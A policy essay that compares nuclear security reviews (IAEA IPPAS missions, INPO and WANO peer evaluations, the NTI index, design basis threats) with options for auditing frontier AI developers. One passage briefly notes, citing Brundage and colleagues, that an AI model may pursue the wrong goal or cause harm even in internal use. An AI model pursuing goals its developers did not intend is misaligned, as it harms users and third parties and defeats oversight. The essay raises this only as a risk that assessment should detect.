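# Nuclear security peer review and indices as models for assessing AI developers

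## What outside assessment has to find out

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other criminal or deliberate unauthorised acts against nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. This is the usual definition, and it comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The IAEA set it out in *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2013), the top document in its guidance on the subject. Nuclear security includes guards and fences, stock-keeping, precautions against disloyal staff, computer security and plans for recovering missing material.

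The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes only roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, together called weapons-usable nuclear material. *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment*, the 2026 guide to a country ranking by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, lists 22 countries that hold a kilogram or more of this material. Sabotage concerns more countries, since an attack on an ordinary power reactor could spread radioactivity even if the site has no weapons-usable material. NTI counts 47 countries, plus Taiwan, with civil facilities that could be attacked.

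### Security, safety and safeguards

Nuclear safety, which is easily confused with security, means running a plant properly, preventing accidents and limiting the damage when one happens. The IAEA (2022) acknowledges in its glossary that no exact line divides the two, but it offers the workable rule that security deals with deliberate acts, while safety deals with harm from radiation whatever the cause. The two can conflict. A safety engineer wants staff to be able to leave quickly through a door in a fire, while a security manager wants the same door to keep intruders out. In its 2013 document, the IAEA therefore asks states to design safety and security measures together, so that neither undermines the other.

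Safeguards are the checks by which the IAEA verifies that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons, so the suspect is the state itself. Nuclear security is concerned with thieves and terrorists instead. Nilsson (2025), who directed the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* how this difference affects the agency's role. It verifies under safeguards agreements, but in security it provides services to states that request them. A safeguards inspector has to allow for the possibility that the host is cheating, while a security reviewer is more like a colleague, because both reviewer and host want to stop the thief.

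Each state is responsible for nuclear security on its own territory, partly because only a government can make the theft of plutonium a crime, license a plant, gather intelligence on likely attackers and send armed police when an attack comes. Governments also regard the subject as part of national security and guard it accordingly. Nilsson writes that physical protection was entirely a domestic matter in the early 1970s. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, obliged its parties to protect material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended the duty to domestic use, storage and transport, but only as far as is reasonable and practicable, and 28 of the convention's 165 parties had yet to ratify it when Nilsson wrote. IAEA guidance remains voluntary. Within a country, the company or agency that holds a site's licence has the prime responsibility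 for guarding it.

Foreign experts have no general right to inspect a country's nuclear security. But other countries have an interest in whether that security is adequate, since material stolen in one place can become a weapon in another. Many of the arrangements for outside assessment exist because of this conflict.

### What a frontier AI developer has to protect

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent checks on these companies, defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. It sorts the risks into four categories. Social effects, such as addiction to AI, have no real nuclear counterpart, but the other three categories are closer to the concerns of nuclear security.

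Theft is the closest parallel between nuclear security and AI security. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies them has the model. A careful inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but it cannot reveal that weights have been copied, because the original stays in place.

Misuse by customers is a less familiar problem in nuclear security. A power station can sell electricity while keeping the public outside its fence, but an AI company sells access to the thing it is trying to control. Some customers will want help with a cyberattack, and the company has to recognise and refuse them while still serving everyone else.

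An AI model can cause harm without an attacker. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of a system that pursues the wrong goal, or performs so unreliably that it harms the user or a third party. In nuclear terms, much of this would count as safety rather than security. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally, so an assessor who looks only at public products will miss part of the risk. An assessment of an AI developer therefore has to cover matters that the nuclear field divides between separate reviews by separate teams.

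### Who knows, and why others cannot simply ask

In both fields, whoever runs the security knows far more about it than anyone else and has reasons to look good. A government wants its public and its neighbours to trust its nuclear programme, and an AI company wants customers, investors and perhaps lenient regulators. Even honest people tend to believe in a security system they spent years building, and they are poorly placed to notice attacks they failed to imagine.

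Secrecy makes outside assessment harder, though much of it is justified. Nilsson points out that technical details of a site's protection must stay confidential, as must information about individuals, for instance in a criminal investigation. Publishing a site's weak points would help attackers. AI companies share that worry and also worry about competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details are rightly confidential, and add that outsiders would often need expert help to interpret them. But they also note that, as a result, the public rarely learns the precise conditions of a test, whether the conclusions hold more generally, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. They conclude that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, and that companies should not be left "checking their own homework".

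The record of incidents mostly cannot show whether nuclear material is well guarded, because serious attempts at theft are rare and a badly guarded store may go decades without losing anything. Attempts to misuse AI models are presumably much more common, but the logs that would show them belong to the developer.

### Four questions

Any arrangement for getting round this problem has to answer four questions, and the answers explain much of what the resulting verdict is worth.

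- Who asks for the assessment? A host that invites reviewers can also decline to, or choose its moment. A body that assesses without an invitation avoids this, but usually has to work from outside.
- What may the assessors see? This ranges from published laws and company policies to guard posts, internal records and interviews with staff.
- What do they measure? They may look for the existence of a rule, compare daily practice with agreed guidance, or try to defeat the protection.
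- Who learns the result? It may be the host alone, a regulator as well, or anyone who cares to read it.

The answers depend on one another. A host that opens its control room to reviewers will normally want confidentiality in return, while a ranking that anyone can check has to rely on public information. Brundage and colleagues try to ease this trade-off by sending the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while giving outsiders a summary or a redacted version. Outsiders then have to trust the auditor's judgement of the material they cannot see.

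### Secure against whom?

An assessor cannot judge whether protection is sufficient without a description of the attacker. A fence that stops a trespasser will not stop a trained team with explosives and a helper inside the plant. The nuclear field therefore uses a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a facility must be able to withstand. It covers the "type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary", according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short definition, *Design-basis threat (DBT)*.

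The IAEA explained in a 2021 guide how a state should write a design basis threat, the description of the attackers a nuclear site must be protected against. The state begins with a national assessment of threats and picks out the adversaries who could cause unacceptable consequences and might want to. It then groups them into credible types, recording details such as numbers, weapons, tools, vehicles, computer skills and help from insiders. The state should not simply add up the most extreme traits of every group, because the result has to be an attacker who could really exist. It then adjusts the description for policy, fits it to the particular site and settles the final version.

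When screening adversaries for the design basis threat, the authorities should not drop one from the list just because existing defences would stop it. If they did, the operator could later remove those defences, since the design basis threat would no longer require them.

Policy openly shapes the assumed attacker at the adjustment stage. Caution about uncertain intelligence tends to make states assume a more capable attacker, while cost may lead them to assume a less capable one. The state also sets a threshold above which it takes over the main responsibility for defence from the operator. A site can therefore meet its design basis threat in full and still fall to a stronger attacker, even if the operator has followed every rule. Two sites in different countries may also have different levels of protection even though both meet their national standards.

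Once the description exists, the operator works out attack scenarios with the regulator, designs its protection to defeat them and sets out the design in a security plan, which the regulator evaluates. According to the NRC, design basis threats have been part of US regulations since 1979, and operators must be able to defend against them "with high assurance". After the attacks of September 2001, the commission revised them to include several coordinated groups of attackers, suicide attacks and cyber threats. The NRC publishes only a general description and keeps the details secret. This is sensible for security, but an outsider who hears that an American plant meets the standard cannot tell exactly what the standard requires.

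Similarly, an AI company's statement that its model weights are secure means little until readers know whether the company was considering a lone hacker, a criminal group, or a foreign intelligence service with an accomplice on the staff.

### Rules on paper and protection that works

Assessors can look at what a host has put in place, or at what happens when someone tries to get past it.

An input measure records what exists on paper or what the host spends, such as a law, policy, commitment or budget. In the 2026 edition of its index, for example, NTI gives countries additional credit for a national regulation that requires operators to test their security plans regularly. This is still an input measure because NTI scores the rule, not the test results, and guards in a high-scoring country might have failed their last three exercises. The obvious AI example is a safety framework, a company's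 published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A grader can quickly check that the document exists, but it is much harder to establish from outside whether staff follow it when a release is running late.

A performance test checks whether protection works against a realistic attempt to defeat it. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines performance testing somewhat more broadly, as checking whether measures are in place as designed, meet set requirements, and are adequate for the threat. Only checking adequacy can reveal a bad design that was carried out faithfully. The standard nuclear example is the staged attack on a plant. According to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, published by the American industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, every security officer takes part in numerous drills and exercises against a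 mock adversary each year. An AI company could do something comparable by hiring penetration testers to break into its network and try to reach the model weights. Companies already share sensitive information with outsiders such as penetration testers, as Brundage and colleagues note.

Performance tests come closer to what an assessor wants to know, but each test covers one scenario on one occasion and costs more than reading a document. The failures it finds are also what the host least wants to publish. Input measures are cheap and comparable across dozens of countries or companies, but their value depends on how closely practice matches the documents.

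### The instruments compared

The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which dates from 1995, sends experts to countries that request them. The IAEA's brochure *International Physical Protection Advisory Service* explains that the host country receives a confidential report about two months after the mission, and the public gets a press release.

Nuclear operators also review one another through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO describes these visits as reviews of safety and reliability, so they are a model for peer review but not a check on security. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the visits began as a voluntary pilot in 1991 and that members were later required to host them.

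The NTI Nuclear Security Index ranks countries using public information. Published AI scorecards grade AI companies on a set of safety indicators, and AI audits verify a company's claims with access to non-public information.

| Instrument | Who asks | What the assessors may see | What they measure | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPAS mission | The host state | Laws, practices and sites that the host opens to them | Practice against international instruments and IAEA guidance | The host; the public gets a press release |
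| Operator peer review | WANO, as a duty of membership | A working plant, from the inside | Strengths and weaknesses in safety and reliability | The operator, in confidence |
| NTI Nuclear Security Index | NTI itself | Public information | Mainly laws, commitments, stocks of material and national conditions | Anyone |
| AI scorecard | The organisation that does the grading | Mostly what companies make public | A set of safety indicators | Anyone |
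| AI audit | Usually the company | Non-public information, on agreed terms | Whether claims hold up and practices meet standards | The company; others see what it and the auditor release |

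## How a country hosts an IAEA security review

A country that wants the IAEA to review its nuclear security must request a mission from the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The first IPPAS teams went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996.

The IAEA had carried out 107 missions by November 2024, when a team went to Zimbabwe (IAEA, 2024). More than 60 countries had hosted at least one, according to *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025). An earlier IAEA count of 96 missions in 57 countries included 22 follow-up missions, and more than 240 experts from 40 countries had served as reviewers by then. The pace has hardly changed in twenty years. The service averaged about five missions a year between 2005 and 2010, according to an IAEA service sheet, and a little over four a year in the decade to 2024.

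### What the reviewers compare practice with

The reviewers work mainly from the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which is binding on its parties, and INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on guarding nuclear material and facilities, now in their fifth revision. The convention uses "shall" where INFCIRC/225 uses "should", but both have the same four aims: to prevent theft, to find and recover missing material, to prevent sabotage, and to limit the release of radiation if sabotage succeeds.

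Under INFCIRC/225, a site also has to detect an intruder, delay him and respond, and the three have to work together. If the doors and barriers held an attacker for eight minutes after the alarm but the armed response took twelve, the site would fail, even if every lock and guard met the regulations. Reviewers therefore need both times to judge whether the protection works.

The IAEA acknowledges in its *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) that a review team may lack the time to judge whether a site's protection is effective, or may lack access to sensitive information such as barrier delay times, response times and the design basis threat. In that case, the team reviews the host's own process for evaluating effectiveness. It also checks that the state has a systematic method for writing its design basis threat, but need not read the resulting document.

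The IAEA wants the experts on a mission to be judgmental, but they give no grade, and the host cannot pass or fail. The agency says a mission is "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". It also calls the missions performance oriented, which refers not to performance tests but to reviewers accepting different national ways of reaching the same aim.

### From the request to the team's arrival

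The process begins with a letter from the government to the IAEA's Division of Nuclear Security, usually through the country's diplomatic mission in Vienna. From this letter to the final report takes nine to twelve months as a rule. The host chooses what the team will review from five modules:

1. the national system of laws, regulators and agencies;
2. a nuclear facility;
3. transport of nuclear material;
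4. radioactive material outside the nuclear industry, such as sources in hospitals and mines;
5. computer security.

The IAEA was still developing a sixth module, on nuclear material accounting and control, in 2025. It recommends starting with the national review, but countries choose which modules to combine. Zimbabwe, which has no nuclear power industry, hosted a mission in 2024 that dealt with radioactive material. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Romania, which hosted the same year, asked for the national, facility, transport and computer security reviews. It also reported that Switzerland covered all five modules for the first time in the follow-up to its 2018 mission.

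The IAEA then appoints one of its staff as technical officer and, with the host's consent, picks an experienced foreign expert as team leader. Three or four months before the mission, the two travel to the host country for a preparatory meeting to settle the schedule, the sites, the people to interview and the rules for handling secrets. The host also agrees to assemble an advance information package containing its laws and regulations, the regulator's powers, staffing and inspection practices, and any public information about the sites. The team should receive the package in English at least a month before the mission. Reviewers see sensitive documents only after they arrive in the country, and the host government decides how many to show them.

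The IAEA proposes the rest of the team, matching expertise to the modules and looking for people from different national traditions. A team might include a nuclear lawyer, a regulator, a specialist in alarms and barriers, someone who knows response forces and a computer security expert. The host sees their short biographies and must approve the final list. Each expert commits about three weeks and signs a confidentiality undertaking. Most are working officials and engineers, so the reviewers on one mission may themselves be reviewed on another. Joseph Sandoval of Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons and research laboratory, led the team that went to China in 2017, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *IAEA Team Completes China Advisory Mission* (2017). Apparently the same man later helped the US Department of Energy prepare for its own review.

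When the department hosted a mission in early 2024, about 70 Sandia employees spent roughly a year preparing for the part at their laboratory, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia participates in voluntary review of nuclear security*. They worked through more than 130 self-assessment items and made over 160 slides. The IAEA encourages this kind of work, and some of the benefit of a mission probably comes from it, since staff from separate departments have to explain their arrangements to one another before they present them to the foreign reviewers. The preparation also means that the reviewers see a site that has had months to get ready.

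### Two weeks in the host country

A mission usually lasts ten working days. After an opening meeting, the experts read documents, interview officials and site staff, and watch practices such as an access check, a regulator's inspection or, if the host agrees, an exercise. They check the information from each source against the others.

The IAEA suggests that the interviews may be the most important part of the mission. Experts have lists of sample questions, but the agency tells them not to use these as a yes/no checklist, interrogate anyone or test the host's staff. The interview is meant to be an open discussion between professionals, and some hosts value this most. In the IAEA's brochure on the service, Petteri Tiippana, head of Finland's nuclear regulator, calls the confidential exchange with foreign experts a key benefit that is not available elsewhere.

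A review team may have to cover a lot with few people and little time, as in the American mission. The IAEA (2024) reports that nine people reviewed the national system and one site between 26 February and 8 March. They spent most of the time in Maryland with the Department of Energy, going through laws and regulations. Four of them visited Sandia in New Mexico, where they toured a small reactor facility used for experiments and training and discussed how the laboratory manages security. A Sandia project lead said that her colleagues had a short time to show their protection "at a very broad level".

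Reviewers can sample more widely in countries with smaller programmes. In Zimbabwe, seven reviewers visited two hospitals, a radioactive waste store and a nickel company, and met the police, the defence forces and the tax authority, among others.

The team compares notes most evenings. Each expert writes up their own area, the others criticise the drafts, and the leader tries to get everyone to agree on the findings.

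### Findings and the report

The findings come in three kinds, and the public sometimes learns how many there were of each.

A recommendation is advice on an improvement the host should make. Reviewers must base it on the most authoritative texts, such as the amended convention or INFCIRC/225. A suggestion is based on more detailed IAEA guides or on good practice elsewhere, and may describe a better way of doing something that already meets the recommendations. A good practice is an arrangement that goes beyond current obligations and could serve as a model for others.

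The IAEA expects recommendations to concern matters that directly affect security, and suggestions to concern matters that affect it less directly. But whether a finding becomes a recommendation or a suggestion also depends on which text the reviewers can cite. A country might therefore receive few recommendations and still have a serious weakness in an area where the top-level documents are brief. The counts are also a poor way to compare countries, since one host may have opened five modules to review and another only one.

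Before the team leaves, it discusses a working draft with its hosts, who can correct misunderstandings and comment on the wording "from a presentational standpoint". The team leader presents the results at an exit meeting and hands over a draft report. The host has four weeks to send comments, after which the technical officer and team leader finish the report. The guidelines give the host no formal veto over a finding. But reviewers who have relied on the host's cooperation for two weeks, and who want other countries to invite them, have some reason to phrase their criticism gently.

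The final report goes to the host. The IAEA keeps one copy, which it marks highly confidential and may not share without the host's permission. The team must destroy or return its sensitive notes. The host decides whether to carry out the recommendations.

### The follow-up

The IAEA recommends a follow-up mission, ideally within three to five years, and tries to send as many of the original reviewers as possible. This is the only stage at which outsiders check whether the first mission achieved anything. The team asks what the host did about each recommendation and suggestion, how it evaluated the changes, and what is still unresolved. It also considers what else has changed since the first mission, including the threat.

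Some hosts can show that a review led to changes. When reviewers returned to Sweden, they found that many earlier recommendations had led to tangible improvements, such as clearer requirements and better cooperation between public authorities, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes improved Swedish nuclear security*. Finland has used the findings of its 2022 mission in rewriting its Nuclear Energy Act.

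But a follow-up needs another invitation. When the IAEA counted 96 missions, there had been 22 follow-ups among 57 host countries, so at least 35 countries had never had one. Some of these had hosted too recently for a follow-up to be due, but even without them, follow-ups would probably not be the norm.

### Who hosts, and how often

The convention had 165 parties when Nilsson counted, so roughly 100 of them have never hosted a mission. Many have little to review beyond radioactive sources in hospitals. The lack of a mission matters more in the 22 countries with weapons-usable material. The United States, the United Kingdom and China have all invited teams, so having nuclear weapons does not prevent a country from hosting one. North Korea has weapons-usable material but is not a member of the IAEA, which offers the missions to its members.

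Among countries that host missions, the interval between them varies a good deal. The dates below for Finland come from World Nuclear News' *Finland has reinforced its nuclear security regime, says IAEA*, those for the United Kingdom from Daily Energy Insider, and those for the United States from the IAEA. For Romania, Japan and the Netherlands, the dates of the most recent missions come from the IAEA and the earlier ones from Nuclear Engineering International.

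| Country | Mission | Next mission | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2009 | 2012 | 3 |
| Japan | 2015 | 2018 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2011 | 2016 | 5 |
| Japan | 2018 | 2024 | 6 |
| Finland | 2012 | 2022 | 10 |
| United States | 2013 | 2024 | 11 |
| Netherlands | 2012 | 2023 | 11 |
| Romania | 2012 | 2024 | 12 |

Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom each had their first follow-up review on the IAEA's schedule. After that, even countries like these, which are among the more willing to host reviews, may go a decade without another. The IAEA added its computer security module only in 2012, so a country that last hosted a review before then would have had no full review of that subject. The amended convention sets no interval between reviews, and INFCIRC/225 recommends only that a state review and update its own system regularly.

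### What follows from the host's choices

The host decides whether and when to have a mission and which modules it covers. In agreement with the IAEA, it also chooses which sites the team visits. These choices limit what anyone can conclude from the result.

The United States has hosted two missions. The first, in 2013, reviewed civil facilities under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (IAEA, 2013). The second, in 2024, reviewed the Department of Energy, which has its own sites and rules. Because these are separate systems, the second mission did not recheck what the first had reviewed. For the 2024 mission, the department chose Sandia, which has trained foreign specialists in physical protection since the 1970s, from nearly 200 sites. A host that wants to make a good impression is unlikely to choose its worst site, and even a host without that motive may prefer one with good documentation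 and staff who are used to visitors.

A review of one site chosen by the host is therefore weak evidence about the other sites. A review of national law is relevant to all of them, because the same law applies everywhere, and this is a good reason for the IAEA to recommend that countries start with a legal review. The facility visit then has the more modest purpose of showing how the rules work in at least one place. The host's choice of site does little harm to that purpose, unless the government later presents the mission as proof that its sites are secure.

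Letting the host choose the site also has some merit. A government that wants help may send the reviewers to the site that worries it most, and it will be more candid about the problems there if no one can use its answers against it. The service was designed for such governments and works less well for those that want an endorsement. Outsiders who have only the press release cannot easily tell which kind of government hosted the review.

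### What the public gets to read

The press releases about these reviews are politely worded. The 2024 team reported that the United States had a "robust" system, reviewers in Romania commended the government's comprehensive efforts, and reviewers in China found strong and sustainable activities. Zimbabwe's system was described more plainly, as "being established". Each team also made recommendations and suggestions, but the press releases leave out what they were.

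Canada went further. Its regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), published the report of its October 2015 mission the following spring. The report concluded that Canada had a mature and well-established system, and it contained three recommendations, 30 suggestions and 21 good practices, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada chooses to share IAEA security report*. One recommendation asked for a review of the regulator's resources, and the other two concerned computer security. The usual press release would not have included these details. The CNSC (2016) blacked out portions to protect sensitive information and thanked the participating companies for making publication possible. A government that wants to publish may therefore also need its operators' cooperation.

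Sweden's regulator also put a report on its website, that of the follow-up mission.

The head of the IAEA presented the final report on the United States to the deputy energy secretary at a ceremony in Vienna in May 2024 (Department of Energy, 2024). *IAEA director cites U.S. nuclear regime as model in IPPAS report* (2024), an article in the trade publication ExchangeMonitor, relayed the government's account, which presented the American system as a model for other countries. A host can thus publicise a report's praise while the criticism stays confidential, and the IAEA cannot release the rest to correct the impression.

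The IAEA is more open about subjects other than security. Its online calendar of missions includes downloadable reports for several reviews of safety and of national nuclear programmes, including one of a Russian power reactor, but none for the American security mission. Disclosing a reactor's safety weakness usually doesn't make an accident more likely, whereas disclosing a security weakness may help an attacker. That risk justifies withholding details such as the position of a faulty camera, but it is harder to see how it justifies withholding the number of recommendations or the share that the host has carried out.

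The IAEA does circulate the good practices. Since 2016 it has kept a database of them, which had more than 500 entries by 2025. Only contact points designated by governments can open it. In 2023 the IAEA also published 100 of the practices, after removing details that could identify the host. One site runs staged attacks with adversaries stronger than its design basis threat, and lets guards fail without blame so that they can learn from it. Another gave its staff playing cards printed with 52 good practices in safety and security. Other countries can borrow such ideas. They might learn more from weaknesses, but there is no equivalent database of those.

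### Should missions be regular?

Several organisations have wanted to make hosting less optional. Joe Sandoval, the Sandia adviser who helped prepare the 2024 mission, told Sandia Lab News that it was based on commitments made at the 2010 and 2016 Nuclear Security Summits of world leaders. The Stanley Center, an American policy foundation, proposed making missions a regular practice in *Making the IAEA IPPAS General and Sustainable* (2019). The Nuclear Threat Initiative relies on reputation, giving countries credit in its index for hosting a mission.

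The argument for regular reviews is that the states with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. If every state hosted a review on a fixed cycle, an invitation would no longer suggest that a state was especially responsible or in trouble, and a refusal would stand out. Reviewers could also track progress, instead of returning after ten years to find new officials.

Governments that object to compulsory reviews on grounds of sovereignty can cite the convention's first fundamental principle, under which responsibility for physical protection within a State "rests entirely with that State". They can also argue that a compulsory visit by foreigners would be close to an inspection, and the IAEA promises that its missions are not inspections. Operators of nuclear power stations have accepted a duty to host one another's reviews through their association, WANO, but they joined as companies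 and did not have to open a national guard force to officials from a rival state.

A host country already controls which secrets the review team sees, and it could keep that control if missions followed a fixed cycle. It would lose the option of having no visit at all. Secrecy is therefore a weaker argument against regular missions than against giving the team the better access it would need to judge effectiveness.

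Capacity is a more practical obstacle. Visiting each of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material every five years would take between four and five missions a year, about as many as the IAEA now carries out in total. Including all the countries with facilities that an attacker could sabotage would take roughly ten a year. A five-year cycle for all 165 parties would take 33 and, with eight experts on each team, would use more people in one year than the service did in its first 25 years. The countries with weapons-usable material are the obvious place to start regular missions, but a cycle for them alone would leave no teams for countries like Zimbabwe, which may benefit most from the advice.

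A regular cycle would also do little about site selection, because a host that still chose the modules and the facility could show reviewers the same well-kept laboratory every five years. A smaller reform might achieve more. Hosts could agree to publish how many recommendations they received and how many they had carried out by the follow-up, without disclosing the recommendations themselves. Canada has already published more than that about its 2015 mission.

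## How nuclear operators rate each other in confidence

Only a government can invite an IPPAS mission. Nuclear power companies, which resemble AI developers more than states do, review one another under a separate system. In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) visits each nuclear power station about every two years and grades it from 1 to 5. The chief executives of all the other operators learn the grade, but the public does not.

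INPO exists because of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. A presidential commission called for strict regulation and also told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded INPO that December, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. WANO, the international association of operators, was formed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, whose members include operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China.

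INPO belongs to the companies it grades. Its 22 members include every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and their dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million. Their chief executives hold most of its board seats. These details come from INPO's own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026.

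### Safety and reliability, with little on security

INPO's reviews, like WANO's, deal mainly with safety and reliability. They cover operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry, training, emergency preparedness, fire protection, industrial safety and broader matters such as leadership. The list does not include guards, alarms or protection against theft.

The nearest equivalent to INPO in security is the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a membership organisation founded in Vienna in 2008. WINS publishes good-practice guides, runs workshops where security managers from different countries compare experience, and offers them professional certification. It does not run a compulsory cycle of plant reviews or issue grades. INPO's record is therefore evidence of how well companies can review one another, but it is little evidence of how well any of them guards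 its plutonium.

### Inside an evaluation

An American station has a full peer review to WANO's standard about every four years, with a smaller INPO visit halfway between. A full review takes 18 to 25 people. In 2011, about a third of a typical team were permanent INPO evaluators, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers from outside the utility under review who joined for a single visit. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, whereas the IAEA's security missions had used a little over 240 experts in 25 years.

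When the oil spill commission described the process, an evaluation took five to six weeks. The team spent two weeks analysing data from the station, two weeks on site and about a week writing up its findings, then perhaps another week going through them with INPO's president.

Evaluators spend much of their time on site watching people work. They put operators through abnormal and emergency conditions in a control room simulator and, when the timing allows, observe refuelling, start-ups and fire drills. They compare what they see with performance objectives in 15 areas. The industry helps to write these objectives, which often go beyond what the law requires. INPO discourages box-ticking, and its reports are not checklists.

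If the team finds a large enough gap, it documents the gap and its causes in an "area for improvement", and INPO follows up on the station's corrective action. Bradshaw (2021), a union official at the Nine Mile Point station in New York, told his members that twenty evaluators had followed jobs across the site for two weeks, and that their preliminary findings were five strengths and two areas for improvement.

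The visit ends with the team briefing the utility's chief executive. The evaluators can also share impressions they could not fully document, such as a sense that managers have stopped listening to bad news. These comments, which INPO's account describes as often intuitive, are meant to get the company to act before its performance drops. Evaluators would probably be less willing to share them if they expected newspapers to report them.

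INPO also monitors each station between visits. Members send it operating data every month, and one INPO employee typically watches about six stations for early signs of decline. Since 2021 the smaller visit has started with a base team of four, and INPO adds more people if the station's performance raises concern. This spares good stations a lot of work, but it depends on the data showing trouble early. A station with good data and a hidden problem may get the least attention, a danger known from the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio.

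### The grades

A grade of 1 is the best. When the oil spill commission looked into the system, about 40 per cent of the 66 sites had a 1, between 40 and 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent, or roughly seven to ten sites, had a 3 or 4. A 5 indicated operational problems serious enough to shut a plant down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

INPO now also sorts stations into three categories by how much attention they need. INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*) that just under 70 per cent of stations were in the category with the lightest oversight, and that INPO wanted 90 per cent there by 2030.

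The NRC, the federal regulator, publishes its own rating. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that five reactors were in the second of the regulator's five categories for 2025 and would need additional inspection. INPO sees reason for extra attention at nearly a third of its stations, a much larger share. The two counts don't cover quite the same plants, and INPO looks for excellence whereas the NRC checks compliance, but INPO's private rating still seems to be the more demanding. The 90 per cent target may put some pressure on INPO to be less demanding, because it both sets the target and decides which stations qualify.

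### Who sees them

The utility's chief executive and the site's managers receive the evaluation report. INPO also briefs a company's board of directors when invited, and it can approach the board without an invitation if the company does not deal with its problems.

At an annual conference, usually in November, INPO's president takes the chief executives (26 of them in 2011) into a private room without their staff and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain there what went wrong, and those with low-rated plants typically describe what they are doing about it. At the dinner afterwards, INPO announces only the plants with a 1 and congratulates them. Claims Journal (2010) reported that attendance at the meeting on evaluations was mandatory. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his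 company's nuclear station but was less sure about its coal plants. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said.

American operators insure their plants against damage, decontamination costs and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that also sees the ratings. In 2011 NEIL's staff could view the ratings at INPO's offices but received no copies. Members have since instructed INPO to give NEIL copies of the evaluation reports. Sites with top ratings pay lower premiums. The size of the discount is not public, so it is hard to judge how much of the pressure on a utility comes from the premium and how much from the meeting.

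The regulator, the NRC, can read the reports but does not normally keep them. Under terms for plants under construction, reproduced in Law Insider's *INPO Activities Sample Clauses*, INPO expects members to let NRC inspectors read its evaluations on site, and makes them available to NRC managers at its Atlanta offices. Keeping the reports out of the NRC's files helps keep them private, because American citizens can request documents that a federal agency holds. The NRC does hold some INPO material, which the two bodies have agreed to protect from disclosure as far as the law permits. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports that a campaign group had requested.

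INPO does not keep breaches of the rules confidential. If its staff learn of one, they tell the utility so that it can report the breach itself. If the utility does not, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

Members of Congress have also worried that the NRC might rely on INPO's work instead of doing its own. In 1991 the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight and found no evidence of it. The NRC does openly use operating data that INPO collects, and it accepts accreditation by a board within INPO's training academy as meeting its rule on staff training.

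Employees may also know their site's grade, and secrets shared that widely tend to leak. Bradshaw's notice, which his union posted on its website, described Nine Mile Point as "currently graded as an INPO 2 plant".

### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's sanctions escalate from a call between chief executives to meetings with the company's board and then suspension of membership. It cannot fine a company or withdraw its licence.

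INPO earned its reputation at the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric owned. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems, and some employees were sleeping at work. INPO was not satisfied with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent more letters. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. The company then submitted a restart plan, which an industry panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

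People in the industry took this as proof of INPO's power. But more than three years passed between the first reports and the change of leadership, and private criticism alone did not fix the plant in that time. Philadelphia Electric gave way only after the regulator shut the plant down. INPO supplied much of the evidence, then made it impossible for the company to claim that its peers supported it.

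### Rees's account and the evidence since

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first detailed account of how the nuclear industry changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Rees argues that every utility was a hostage to the worst-run plant in the country, because the public and the government would hold another accident against all of them. Officials told him that each company had operated in isolation before the accident. Afterwards the companies accepted a common standard and pressed one another to meet it. He calls this communitarian regulation and considers it a surprising success.

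His book is a case study of one industry and relies a good deal on insiders' accounts of the change. It explains well how the pressure worked but cannot show what would have happened without INPO.

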